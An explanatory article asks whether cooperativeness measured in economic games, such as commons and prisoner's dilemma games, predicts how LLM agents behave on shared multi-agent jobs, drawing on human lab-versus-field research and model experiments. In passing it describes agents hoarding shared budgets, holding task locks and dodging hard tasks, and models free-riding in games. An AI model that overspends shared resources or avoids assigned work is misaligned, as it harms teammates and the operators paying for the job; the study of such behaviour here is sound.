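# Does cooperativeness measured in experiments predict how AI agents behave in shared tasks?

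## What does it mean for an AI agent to be cooperative in a test and at work?

Cooperativeness is the tendency to give something up, or pass up a gain, for the benefit of a group. Economists and psychologists have long measured it in people with short games in which players divide money, pay into a common fund or limit what they take from a shared supply. In the past few years, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play the same games, and some models share much more than others. Meanwhile, developers have begun to assign several models to one job, with a shared budget and shared files. Whether a model that shares in the games also shares on the job is a separate question, and it is easy to confuse the two because several of the terms involved have more than one meaning.

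### Agents, and what they have in common

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It chooses a move or uses a tool (a web search, a file edit, a program it has just written), reads the result and chooses again. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent. Game theorists use the word more loosely, for anything that picks its actions by a strategy. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the looser meaning, because the players in its games are short programs that a language model wrote before play began.

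A multi-agent task is a job that several agents do together. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding tool, describes one way to organize such a job. One copy of the model, the lead, splits the job into tasks, starts up teammates and combines their results. The teammates take tasks from a shared list and write to one another through mailboxes. Each sees the project's files, its own starting instructions and any messages it receives, but not the lead's earlier conversation. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most work, because costs rise in proportion to the number of agents, and larger teams are more likely to interfere with one another's work.

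Such a team can easily face a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating but all lose if none cooperates. A shared spending limit can create one. Developers charge for what a model reads and writes by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, which covers customers who run its models from their own programs, sets a limit of $500 a month for an organisation on the lowest standard tier. Once the organisation reaches that limit, its requests fail until the next month unless it obtains a higher one. If agents share the limit, one that runs ten extra checks on its own piece of the job improves that piece slightly but makes the others less likely to finish.

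Computing time works the same way. Anthropic caps the tokens that a whole organisation can use per minute. In its own example, the cap is 40,000, and the administrator can limit one group of users to 30,000, which keeps at least 10,000 free for the rest without relying on anyone's restraint.

A shared codebase is a commons too, though a less obvious one. Teammates work in the same copy of the project, so two who edit the same file overwrite each other's work. Anthropic therefore advises users to give each teammate its own set of files.

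Dividing up work can give an agent a reason not to cooperate with its team, even though it has no money of its own and, where the team has one owner, every member is nominally working toward the same product. An agent told to build a good statistical model will probably build a better one if it takes more of the shared budget, even if other agents go short. The dilemma is sharper when the agents serve different people. Willis and colleagues describe many AI assistants, each with its own user, sharing an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant can consume heavily for its user or hold back, but if too many consume heavily, the service slows down for all of them. The assistants are anonymous and have no channel through which to agree on a norm. The same paper cites a real case in which crawlers, programs that gather text from the web to train language models, overloaded some small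 code-hosting sites and knocked them offline. Crawlers are usually ordinary programs, so the case is evidence that the dilemma exists but doesn't show how any model is disposed to behave.

### A commons game in numbers

Games strip all this down to a few rules. The one below takes its payoffs from a University of Michigan study, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Ten players share a pool of 100 tokens, which here are just counters worth one point each. Every player takes between 0 and 10 of them. The experimenter then triples whatever remains and splits it equally among the ten. If a player takes *x* and the whole group takes *X*, the player's payoff is

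*x* + 3 × (100 − *X*) / 10.

| What the players do | Tokens remaining | Equal share after tripling | A taker's payoff | An abstainer's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take 0 | 100 | 30 | – | 30 | 300 |
| One takes 10, nine take 0 | 90 | 27 | 37 | 27 | 280 |
| Nine take 10, one takes 0 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 120 |
| All take 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – | 100 |

A token is worth 1 point to a player who takes it. In the pool it becomes 3 points, shared equally among the ten players, so each receives 0.3. A player who takes a token therefore gains 0.7, while the other nine lose 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total, leaving the group 2 points worse off. These amounts are the same whatever the other players do. A player who cares only about their own score in a single round should therefore take all ten of their tokens. If everyone does this, each player gets 10 points, when they could each have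 had 30 by leaving every token in the pool.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. The only equilibrium in this game is "all take 10", where a player who alone switches to taking 0 lowers their payoff from 10 to 3. "All take 0" is not an equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to taking 10 raises their payoff from 30 to 37.

A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. "All take 10" is not a Pareto optimum, since switching to "all take 0" would give every player 20 more points. "All take 0" is one. The outcome with one taker and nine abstainers is also a Pareto optimum, because any change that helps one of the abstainers leaves the taker with less than 37 points. It qualifies despite being unfair because the definition does not require fairness. When researchers score a model by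 its distance from *the* Pareto optimum of this game, they mean the outcome in which all take nothing, which also has the largest total.

Scores are harder to interpret when the same players meet over several rounds. Even a selfish player may benefit from taking less, as long as the others respond by taking less too. A player can therefore take few tokens out of generosity or to gain more later, and the number of tokens taken doesn't distinguish between these motives.

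### From the game to the workplace to the field

In a game, an agent receives a short text. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, reprint one for the dictator game, in which one player divides ten euros with a stranger. It contains a few lines of rules, a question about how much to hand over and an instruction to leave out any reasoning. The model returns a number, and the experiment ends. Lu and colleagues note that such experiments cost less than those with people, and that researchers can control the conditions and repeat the experiments at will. The control can be nearly total. In the games that Willis and colleagues ran, a player can only cooperate or defect, so they could test each program against every course that its opponents' play could take in a four-player game of seven rounds, 5,461 situations in all. A score from a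 controlled experiment like these is a laboratory measure.

A simulated workplace is a realistic joint task that researchers build to test agents. In the Michigan study's version, teams of agents analyse a dataset and write a scientific report using a single pool of credits. Compared with a game, this adds tools, many more steps, and roles that depend on one another. The researchers still set the budget, know the right answer and can run the same job with a different model, but each move is harder to interpret. In the commons game, each token an agent takes leaves every other player exactly 0.3 worse off. In the workplace, a program run that uses many credits might be greed, diligence, or the third attempt to fix a typing error, and there is no formula for how much an unselfish agent would have spent. The result also depends more on skill, because an agent needs very little to answer "0"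 in a game and a lot to leave credits for its colleagues while finishing its own part.

The field is work that nobody set up to measure cooperation, and a field measure is a record of how agents behave there. Such work has real owners and real consequences, and it often lasts much longer than a test. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on single projects. One group spent close to a week writing a web browser, producing over a million lines of code. The account has obvious gaps as evidence about cooperation, starting with the fact that it comes from the developer. The engineers also changed the rules whenever the agents got stuck, which made sense for building a browser but would ruin a measurement. Lin reports that some models kept to long tasks better than others, but only as an impression,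 without figures.

### Conduct and team performance

Conduct is how agents treat one another and shared resources, such as whether they help, share, withhold or overuse. Team performance is how good the joint product is. People often conflate the two, but a team can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose two teams, each with four agents and a $10 budget, have to analyse some data and write a report. In the first team, every agent answers its colleagues' questions at length and rechecks their figures on request, and the team runs out of money with the report half finished. In the second, the agent that builds the statistical model ignores all requests and spends $8 on its own runs. It finds the right answer, and the writer uses the remaining $2 to produce a correct report. Anyone who judged the teams by their reports would rate the second as more cooperative, even though its modelling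 agent acted selfishly.

Agent teams can fail even when every member is willing to cooperate. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares agent teams with networks of computers and finds that teams that organise themselves have the same problems as the networks. Members work from conflicting versions, spend too much time on messages, and wait for the slowest member. At Cursor, the agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, with a lock so that no two could claim the same one. According to Lin, agents held the lock too long or never released it, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. Under a different scheme without locks, the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Performance improved when the engineers removed much of the need for cooperation by splitting the agents into planners, which create tasks,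 and workers, which finish them without coordinating with other workers.

Bad planning can also be mistaken for selfishness. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) tests how well models divide a limited budget among several problems. In one run, DeepSeek-Chat had ten actions for six programming problems and used all ten on one problem without solving it. It used five to write and rewrite the program, three to repair errors, one to produce a version that would at least compile, and the last to do a trial run. An allocation chosen with hindsight would have solved four problems with eight actions. The agent was working alone, so it wasn't depriving anyone else, but in a team with a shared budget the same use of actions would look like greed.

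### Three things one might want to predict

The games could predict behaviour at work in at least three senses. They could predict which of two models will cooperate more, how often a given model will cooperate, or whether a new instruction or further training that raises a model's game score will also improve its work.

Some invented figures show how the answers can differ. Suppose model A holds back in 80% of game rounds and model B in 60%. At work, when money is short, A leaves some for its colleagues in 30% of cases and B in 10%. The games rank the two models correctly, so a buyer who used them to choose A chose well. But they overstate how often A is considerate at work, so an operator who expected 80% would be wrong. Now suppose B's developer adds a sentence to its instructions that raises its game figure to 85% but leaves its work figure at 10%. B now scores higher than A in the games,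 so a buyer who relies on them would pick the model that is less considerate at work.

The three also call for different evidence. To check a ranking, researchers need a fair number of models and a score for each in both settings. To check a level, they need a common unit, and nobody knows how to convert tokens left in a pool into dollars left in a budget. To check the effect of a change, they have to make the change and then observe the work, because a correlation across models doesn't show what the change would do. For example, more capable models might both play the games better and write better reports. Scores and report quality would then rise together from model to model, but coaching one model to take fewer tokens would not improve its reports.

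Giving both models the same test is not enough even to rank them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems by simulated attack, argues that an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. If A has understood the tripling rule and B has not, the amounts they take in the commons game do not measure the same thing.

### Three kinds of validity

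Psychologists have terms for these worries. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property it is named after. Predictive validity is whether a test score forecasts a separate, later or more realistic outcome. External validity is whether a finding holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it.

A test can predict some of an agent's behavior at work without measuring cooperativeness. If how much a model takes in the commons game mostly reflected how well it reads instructions, the test might predict the quality of its reports rather well but still be a poor measure of cooperativeness. It would then mislead anyone who used it to guess how the model treats its teammates.

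Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels, which helps to locate such a fault. The first is a broad background concept, such as cooperation. The second is a systematised version of that concept with a workable definition, such as giving something up for the group. The third is the instrument, such as the commons game, and the fourth is the individual measurements, such as three tokens taken in round two. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. This is tempting with cooperation because the games are already labelled as cooperation games.

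Researchers do not routinely check language model tests in general against more realistic settings. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced such tests. Most of the tests measured ability, and few had any bearing on cooperation. Fewer than 10% of the tests used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some tasks constructed for the test. Just over half of the articles gave some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

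## Do people's choices in cooperation games predict what they do outside them?

Economists have argued over this question for about twenty years. They can often observe the same person in a game and in ordinary life, but the results so far are mixed. Brazilian fishers who cooperated more in a game also exploited their fishing grounds less. In a different experiment, people who had never given to certain charities gave them 60% of their experimental money.

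### How to compare a game with ordinary life

The crudest method compares the average behaviour of one group of people in a laboratory with that of another group in the field. If the averages differ, the cause could be the setting or the people. Measuring the same people in both places rules out the second explanation and lets researchers test whether those who give most in the game also give most outside it.

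Researchers usually answer this question with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, behaviour outside the game rises in a perfect straight line with the game score, and at 0 it has no straight-line relationship with the score. A correlation reflects how people rank against each other, so it can be high even if everyone gives far more in the game than outside it. The 60% figure comes from a study of donations by Benz and Meier, described in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007). The study found some correlation between what people gave in the laboratory and what they gave outside it, but the people who gave nothing in the two years after the experiment had given away more than half of their money during it.

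A correlation can also come from something other than cooperativeness. Overfishing hurts other fishers now and everyone later, including the person who overfishes. A fisher may therefore hold back because he cares about the others or because he is patient enough to wait for a bigger catch. *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011) measured both traits, so fishers who are equally patient but differ in cooperativeness can be compared. Controls of this kind rule out only the traits that a study measures.

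Chance can also produce a correlation. A researcher who compares five games with four kinds of field behaviour tests twenty pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about one pair will look significant even if none of the games predicts anything. Repeating the test on new people guards against this, and recruiting them from a different place also guards against a result that depends on the customs of one village.

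Noise works in the opposite direction and hides links that exist. Statisticians call a measure's agreement with a repeat of itself its reliability. If the true correlation between two traits is *r*, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is roughly

*r* × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure).

Suppose the true correlation between cooperation in a game and cooperation outside it is 0.5, the game has a reliability of 0.6, and the field measure is a single donation with a reliability of 0.3. The expected observed correlation is then only 0.21. A weak result can therefore mean that the game barely predicts behavior outside it, or that researchers observed each person too few times to see how they usually behave.

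### Why a game might mislead

Steven Levitt and John List, two economists at the University of Chicago, wrote the best-known case for caution. They accept that people care about others. What they doubt is that the laboratory shows how much. In their model, a person's satisfaction from an action *a* is

*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*W* is the part that comes from wealth, and it depends on the stakes, *v*. *M* is the moral part, and it depends on *v*, on the strength of the social norm against the action, *n*, and on the amount of scrutiny, *s*. If an observer walks in while someone is deciding whether to keep $10 or share it, *s* rises and keeping the money feels worse, though it is worth the same in dollars. The person therefore shares more. People in a laboratory know that someone is recording their choices, so Levitt and List expect them to be more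 generous there than in most of ordinary life.

There is decent evidence that people give more when they feel watched. When Hoffman and colleagues had people divide $10 in a dictator game under normal conditions, 22 of 48 players gave away at least $3. When the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List acknowledge that two other teams have since published data that cast doubt on this result. In a study by Haley and Fessler, showing a pair of eyes on the computer screen raised the share of players who gave anything from 55% to 88%.

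List's own experiment compared how sports-card dealers behaved when they knew they were being studied and when they did not. In the laboratory, dealers chose the quality of card to give buyers who offered different prices. They gave better cards to buyers who offered more, though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. There, quality had little to do with price if the dealer believed that the buyer could not have the card graded or was unlikely to return. Dealers provided high quality when a buyer could check it and might come back, as a purely selfish dealer would too.

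Workers on a British fruit farm were in a similar situation without playing a game. Under their pay scheme, a worker who picked quickly lowered the others' pay. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul found that workers took this harm into account only when their colleagues could see how much they picked.

Being watched changes how people rank in cooperativeness only if it affects some of them more than others. Suppose Ann gives $5 when watched and nothing otherwise, while Ben gives $3 either way. Ann would rank first in the laboratory, but Ben would be the better colleague when nobody was watching. Most of the evidence Levitt and List collect concerns averages, so it bears more on how much people cooperate overall than on who cooperates more than others.

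Context is harder to control than scrutiny, because people bring some of it with them. Players cooperate at different rates depending on whether the same game is called the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. Henrich and colleagues played nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies and found large differences, which they traced to daily life. In one of these, the public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. The Orma gave generously, having recognised the game as a version of the *harambee*, a collection that households make for a road or a school. This can be seen as a fault in the game, since the experimenter did not intend to measure the harambee. But it also suggests that a game may predict behaviour well when players recognise something from their own lives in it.

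People seem to give a smaller share when the stakes are higher, though the evidence is mixed. When Carpenter, Verhoogen and Burks raised the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% ($4) to 20% ($20). Another team found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40.

Laboratory results may also mislead because most subjects are student volunteers, who may be unusually keen to please. Some of the card dealers List invited to his laboratory declined, and he later observed them at the show without their knowledge. They treated buyers somewhat worse than dealers who had accepted the invitation did, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Laboratory subjects aren't always more cooperative than other people, though. Chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and more trustworthy in a game than Costa Rican students.

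Levitt and List add that a game offers very few options. In ordinary life people can avoid a request, and Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found that some subjects would pay to avoid playing the dictator game. In other experiments, players who could also take money from the other person gave much less. Games are also short. Gneezy and List gave some workers in a real job an unexpectedly generous wage, and those workers put in more effort than the others for only the first few hours.

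### Camerer's reply

Colin Camerer, an experimental economist, replied that none of these features necessarily makes a laboratory result misleading, and that studies directly comparing laboratory and field behaviour were more favourable than Levitt and List implied. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a student's essay on the exchange, he was mainly answering a companion paper about laboratory behaviour in general. Levitt and List expected laboratory results to be most misleading in games with a strong moral component, which include every game about sharing. Laboratory and field results could therefore agree well across experimental economics as a whole but poorly in cooperation games.

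The two sides also mean different things by agreement between the laboratory and the field. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reviewed experiments that social scientists had run in parallel in both settings. They compared effects, such as whether a change in wording that raises donations in the laboratory also raises them outside. They found that the effects generally matched, but cautioned that the published pairs may overstate the agreement. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test an intervention in a game first, but it leaves open whether the people who give more in a game also give more outside it. A change can raise everyone's donations by the same amount in both settings even if the most generous people in one are not the most generous in the other.

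List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, has since argued that economists are wrong to treat the success of field experiments as evidence against laboratory ones. In a natural field experiment, people don't know they are being studied, so scrutiny doesn't affect their behaviour and the sample isn't limited to volunteers. But the researcher has to accept the market as it is, whereas in a laboratory they can create the conditions needed to isolate a cause. On this view, economists need both kinds of experiment, and the dispute over which is better was partly a mistake.

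### Forests and fishing grounds

In 2007, Levitt and List wrote that they knew of no evidence that people with strong social preferences in the laboratory behave similarly outside it, although they had reported Benz and Meier's correlation a few pages earlier. They thought such evidence could be collected, and two teams collected it within four years.

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a forest in common. They used a public goods game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Researchers usually identify them by asking players how much they would contribute for each amount their partner might contribute. Rustagi and colleagues also surveyed group members about monitoring, the tiresome work of watching the forest for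 rule-breakers. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully.

Monitoring was a key part of the explanation, because conditional cooperators used it to stop others from overusing the forest. The game's contribution figures did not record this behavior. A group whose members took little wood but never challenged strangers who came to cut trees might have done just as well in the game and still lost its forest.

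The finding is also about groups, so it doesn't establish that each conditional cooperator used the forest carefully. Evidence about groups may be more useful to a buyer of AI teams. But the condition of a forest is closer to team performance than to conduct, and a group can succeed for reasons other than its members' characters. In a later paper, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi found that forests did best where groups had both formal rules on use and cooperative values, and that neither was enough alone. The result held after he accounted for pre-existing differences and the fact that groups do not form at random.

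Fehr and Leibbrandt studied individual fishers whose main, and often only, source of income was open fishing grounds. They measured restraint from the fishing gear, since wide mesh lets young fish escape. Fishers who contributed more in a public goods game exploited the grounds less, and so did those who showed more patience in a separate experiment. Fehr and Leibbrandt conclude that cooperativeness and patience are distinct traits, each associated with conservation. This partly answers the complaint about scrutiny, because fishers choose their nets long before any economist arrives and lose income by using wide mesh.

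Both studies used what Gneezy and Imas (2016), in *Lab in the Field*, call the lab-in-the-field method, in which researchers take a standard laboratory game to the people whose behaviour they want to understand. This avoids the worry that students may not represent those people, but it does not show whether cooperative people work differently or work changes how people play. Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *Ode to the Sea*, compared Brazilian fishers who work in crews on the sea with fishers who work alone on a lake, and found that the crews were more cooperative in the games. If working in crews makes people cooperative, then the games measure a habit learned at work, which may predict behaviour in that workplace very well but be little help in predicting how the same person would behave in a new one.

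### Anglers, diners and donors

Cooperation in a game does not always carry over to a similar situation outside it. Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe found that students in a laboratory game were reluctant to gain at each other's expense. Other students from the same university population faced a similar problem over a real meal in a restaurant and showed no sign of cooperation. The researchers suspected that some of the apparent kindness in the laboratory came from confusion about an unfamiliar task.

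Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, set up a social dilemma among recreational anglers at a private pond. A group earned more if its members caught fewer fish, but the anglers did not fish any less. The researchers then changed the set-up one piece at a time and found that the result was due to the activity, not to the kind of people or the absence of a laboratory. People who will give up abstract points to help a group may be unwilling to give up the fishing they came to do.

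These studies contradict the one on Brazilian fishers less directly than they first appear to. They compare how much people cooperate on average in different settings, so they are evidence that average cooperation in a game is a poor guide to average cooperation outside it. The most cooperative players might still have been the most considerate diners, but the restaurant study couldn't have detected this because it used different students in each setting.

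Two other studies are harder to explain away because they compared the same people's behaviour in and outside the games. Laury and Taylor estimated each subject's altruism from a public goods game, then offered a chance to contribute to a real public good, a charity that plants trees in cities, and found little correlation between the two. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, used several games, several kinds of field behaviour and participants' own reports of their past behaviour. Choices in the games explained both the field behaviour and the reported behaviour poorly. They also pooled the earlier studies and found a weak link on average. They confine their criticism to games of this type, and regard laboratory experiments in general as useful and necessary.

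### Is there such a thing as a cooperative person?

If people had no general disposition to cooperate, their choices in cooperation games would usually fail to predict what they do elsewhere. Psychologists have long suspected that there is no such disposition. Levitt and List cite Hartshorne and May, who reported in 1928 that the people who cheat in one situation are not the ones who cheat in another.

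Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014), in *Humans Display a 'Cooperative Phenotype' that is Domain General and Temporally Stable*, found by contrast that choices in games are related to behavior outside them. People who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and to do so again when tested later. Their choices also correlated with what they reported about themselves and with their willingness to put real effort into helping in a task that was not a game. Willingness to punish selfish players, however, was not part of the same disposition, so a generous colleague may not be the one who speaks up about waste. This is in some tension with the evidence from the Ethiopian forests, where cooperation held up because people were prepared to enforce it.

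The two positions conflict less than their wording suggests, because a disposition can be real and still explain only a small part of what someone does on a given day. Most of the behaviour Peysakhovich and colleagues compared also took place in research studies, where people know that somebody will look at the results. A wish to appear decent across these studies would produce some of the same correlations.

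### When the games did best

With so few studies, any pattern is an interpretation and not a tested result, but the two clearest successes share three features. The game and the field posed the same kind of problem, a shared resource that anyone can overuse. The field measure summed many decisions over a long time, which makes it less noisy than a single donation. The subjects also had few other ways to be considerate about that resource. In the tree-planting study, by contrast, a generous person who kept the money and spent Saturday helping a neighbour would count as selfish.

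Matching the payoffs is not enough to make two situations alike, as the anglers showed. Their dilemma had the structure of a public goods game, but the payoff formula left out the pleasure of catching fish. The situations also have to match in what people want from the activity, what they think is normal there and what else they could do.

### What carries over to language models

Researchers who study models can avoid several of these problems. People remember a game they have played and may behave differently afterwards, whereas a model can start each time without that memory. Fishing in a crew can make people more cooperative, but a finished model does not learn from its work unless someone retrains it or gives it a memory, so the work is less likely to affect how it plays the game. Nobody could assign Ethiopian villagers to forest groups, but a researcher can put four copies of one model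 on a team, swap one for a different model and see what changes. Researchers can also copy Stoop and colleagues by turning a commons game into a software job one feature at a time, until behaviour in the original game no longer predicts behaviour in the new version.

Repeating measurements and averaging the results deals with noise, provided that researchers repeat both the game and the job. In the earlier example, a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.21. If each model plays the game ten times and the researcher averages the results, the game's reliability rises from 0.6 to about 0.94. The expected correlation rises only to 0.27, because the measure of work is still a single noisy job. Averaging ten jobs per model as well would raise it to 0.44. Games are easier to repeat than long jobs, so researchers may be tempted to repeat only the games, even though repeating the jobs would help more.

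The Michigan study has 41 models, slightly fewer than the number of forest groups in Ethiopia. Running a model more times, or running a thousand copies of it, still gives only one subject. With 41 independent cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant at the usual 5% level, whereas with a thousand people 0.06 would be enough. A correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.56, so the cooperation measure could be useless as a predictor or rather good. The models are also not independent, because several come from the same developer and share training methods or data, which makes the effective number smaller. With so few models, it is also hard to separate cooperativeness from general ability, size and developer.

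For AI models, the check on new groups should therefore use models from a developer absent from the first sample, or models released later. Rerunning the same 41 would only test whether their scores are stable, and they may not be, because a model's choices can shift with the wording of a game.

Some of Levitt and List's concerns apply to models in a different form. Researchers choose which models to test instead of relying on volunteers, and they often test them with plain instructions, while a company deploys them with pages of its own instructions. Higher stakes are also harder to define for a model. A smaller catch means less income for a fisher, and $100 is worth more than $10 to a student, but it is unclear what, if anything, makes 100 points worth more than 10 to a language model. There is therefore no obvious way to find out whether a model would remain as generous when the stakes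 are higher.

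## How far does a model's cooperativeness depend on the game, the wording, the partners and the rules?

The stakes of a game are only numbers in a prompt for a language model, so researchers can raise them a thousandfold without paying out more money. In one experiment that did this, xAI's Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at one level of stakes and 91% at another. A different partner or different rules can change a model's behaviour just as much. If a model's cooperativeness score depends heavily on details that the game doesn't share with a job, it will poorly predict the model's behaviour on that job.

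### What counts as repeating a test

If a game has a reliability of 0.6 and the measure of work has a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would be measured as 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.32. But a game's reliability depends on what researchers hold fixed when they repeat the test.

An invented example shows how much rewording a prompt can lower a test's reliability. The models' scores have a variance of 10 units. Of these, 4 come from differences in how much the models cooperate on average over all reasonable wordings of the game, and 5 come from each model's own response to the particular wording. The last unit is chance, because a model doesn't always make the same choice when it receives the same prompt twice. If a researcher repeats the test with an identical prompt, the response to the wording repeats too, so the reliability is (4 + 5)/10, or 0.9. It falls to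 4/10, or 0.4, if the researcher rewords the prompt.

Workplace tasks never use the game's wording, so the relevant reliability is 0.4. With the same measure of work, the expected correlation is then 0.26, rather than the 0.40 that a researcher who reused the identical prompt would expect. Averaging ten runs of one wording raises the reliability only from 0.4 to 0.44, while averaging single runs of ten different wordings raises it to 0.87.

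A model's sensitivity to wording can be useful for prediction. If the job's instructions resemble one version of the game, that version may predict behaviour on the job better than the average of all versions. The same applies to partners and rules. Whether this sensitivity helps or hinders prediction, the researcher has to know how large it is.

### The same game in different units

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Earlier work found that models differ in how much their choices depend on the game itself and how much on the story around it. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of scaling the payoffs, which should make no difference.

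Researchers had each of five models play ten-round games against a copy of itself. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation in which each player tries to keep its total penalty low. If both cooperate, each receives a penalty of 2, and if both defect, each receives 6. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves every comparison between the options unchanged. They also varied the language of the prompt and told each player in one line that it was either cooperative or selfish. In total, the models made 200,000 decisions.

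| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest cooperation rate at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok has both the lowest and the highest cooperation rate of the five models. Changing only the units moves it from the least cooperative to the most cooperative, so a ranking of the models based on this game would depend on the units used.

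Average cooperation across the five models rises with the stakes, but much of that rise comes from Grok, so it doesn't show that models in general become more generous. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperates more at larger scales, Qwen cooperates slightly less, and Claude Haiku cooperates less at some of the small scales and then recovers. The largest changes occur where the penalties are fractions, and the models share no common pattern between ordinary numbers and very large ones. A researcher who uses only whole numbers would probably avoid the largest changes.

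One explanation Han and colleagues consider is that fractional payoffs are rare in text and that models split them into different tokens. We can't tell from the study whether the models responded to unusual numerals or to higher stakes.

When no penalty was greater than 1, all five models cooperated more if a one-line instruction told them they were selfish than if it told them they were cooperative. For Qwen the gap was 91 percentage points, and it was still 68 points at the larger scales. Grok also cooperated more under the selfish instruction at every scale. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative instruction, by 21 and 22 points. The researchers don't know the reason. In an interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police, but this wouldn't explain why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini when the units changed.

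Operators often put instructions like this in an agent's prompt, and testing them in a game can mislead operators about whether they make the agent more or less cooperative. An operator who tested "You are cooperative" in the fractional version would conclude that it makes Gemini more selfish, but would conclude the opposite from the whole-number version.

Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt, and the most cooperative language differed from model to model. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but instruct the player to maximise a reward, so this mistake may explain the differences between languages. The study provides stronger evidence that models respond differently to stakes. These differences accounted for three times as much variance as any effect of stakes that the models shared. Researchers can correct for a shared effect by testing every model under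 the same conditions, but when each model responds differently, the choice of conditions determines which model ranks highest. The Michigan study also tested the wording of its prompts.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

In 2025, it looked as if reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, might be less cooperative than other models. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that these models often free-rode in a public goods game, contributing little while benefiting from what others put in.

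Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player first chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each player then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's common project. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. If all seven players were in one group, a player got back about 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each one it contributed, so keeping a token was better for that player but worse for the group. The prompt gave the players no goal.

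| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of contributions of 5 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
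| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

Every reasoning model gave less on average than every other model. But the reasoning models all came from OpenAI, so the gap could reflect something else about how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI's non-reasoning models gave more, which is evidence against this explanation, but there were only two of them. The three settings of o3-mini are a more direct test because they vary the amount of reasoning within one model. Its average contribution rose with more reasoning. This evidence is also thin, because the researchers ran the highest setting only once, and nearly a third of the contributions in that run were 5 tokens or fewer.

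Later results weaken the division further. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. When the models played a game only once, all the recent ones defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, but it free-rode in roughly 80% of the public goods games. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced.

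In this experiment, Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was doing what the prompt asked. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation also doesn't look much like kindness, because in some cases it identified that defecting would score more points but chose at random to stay unpredictable. A higher cooperation rate in this game may therefore partly reflect worse play.

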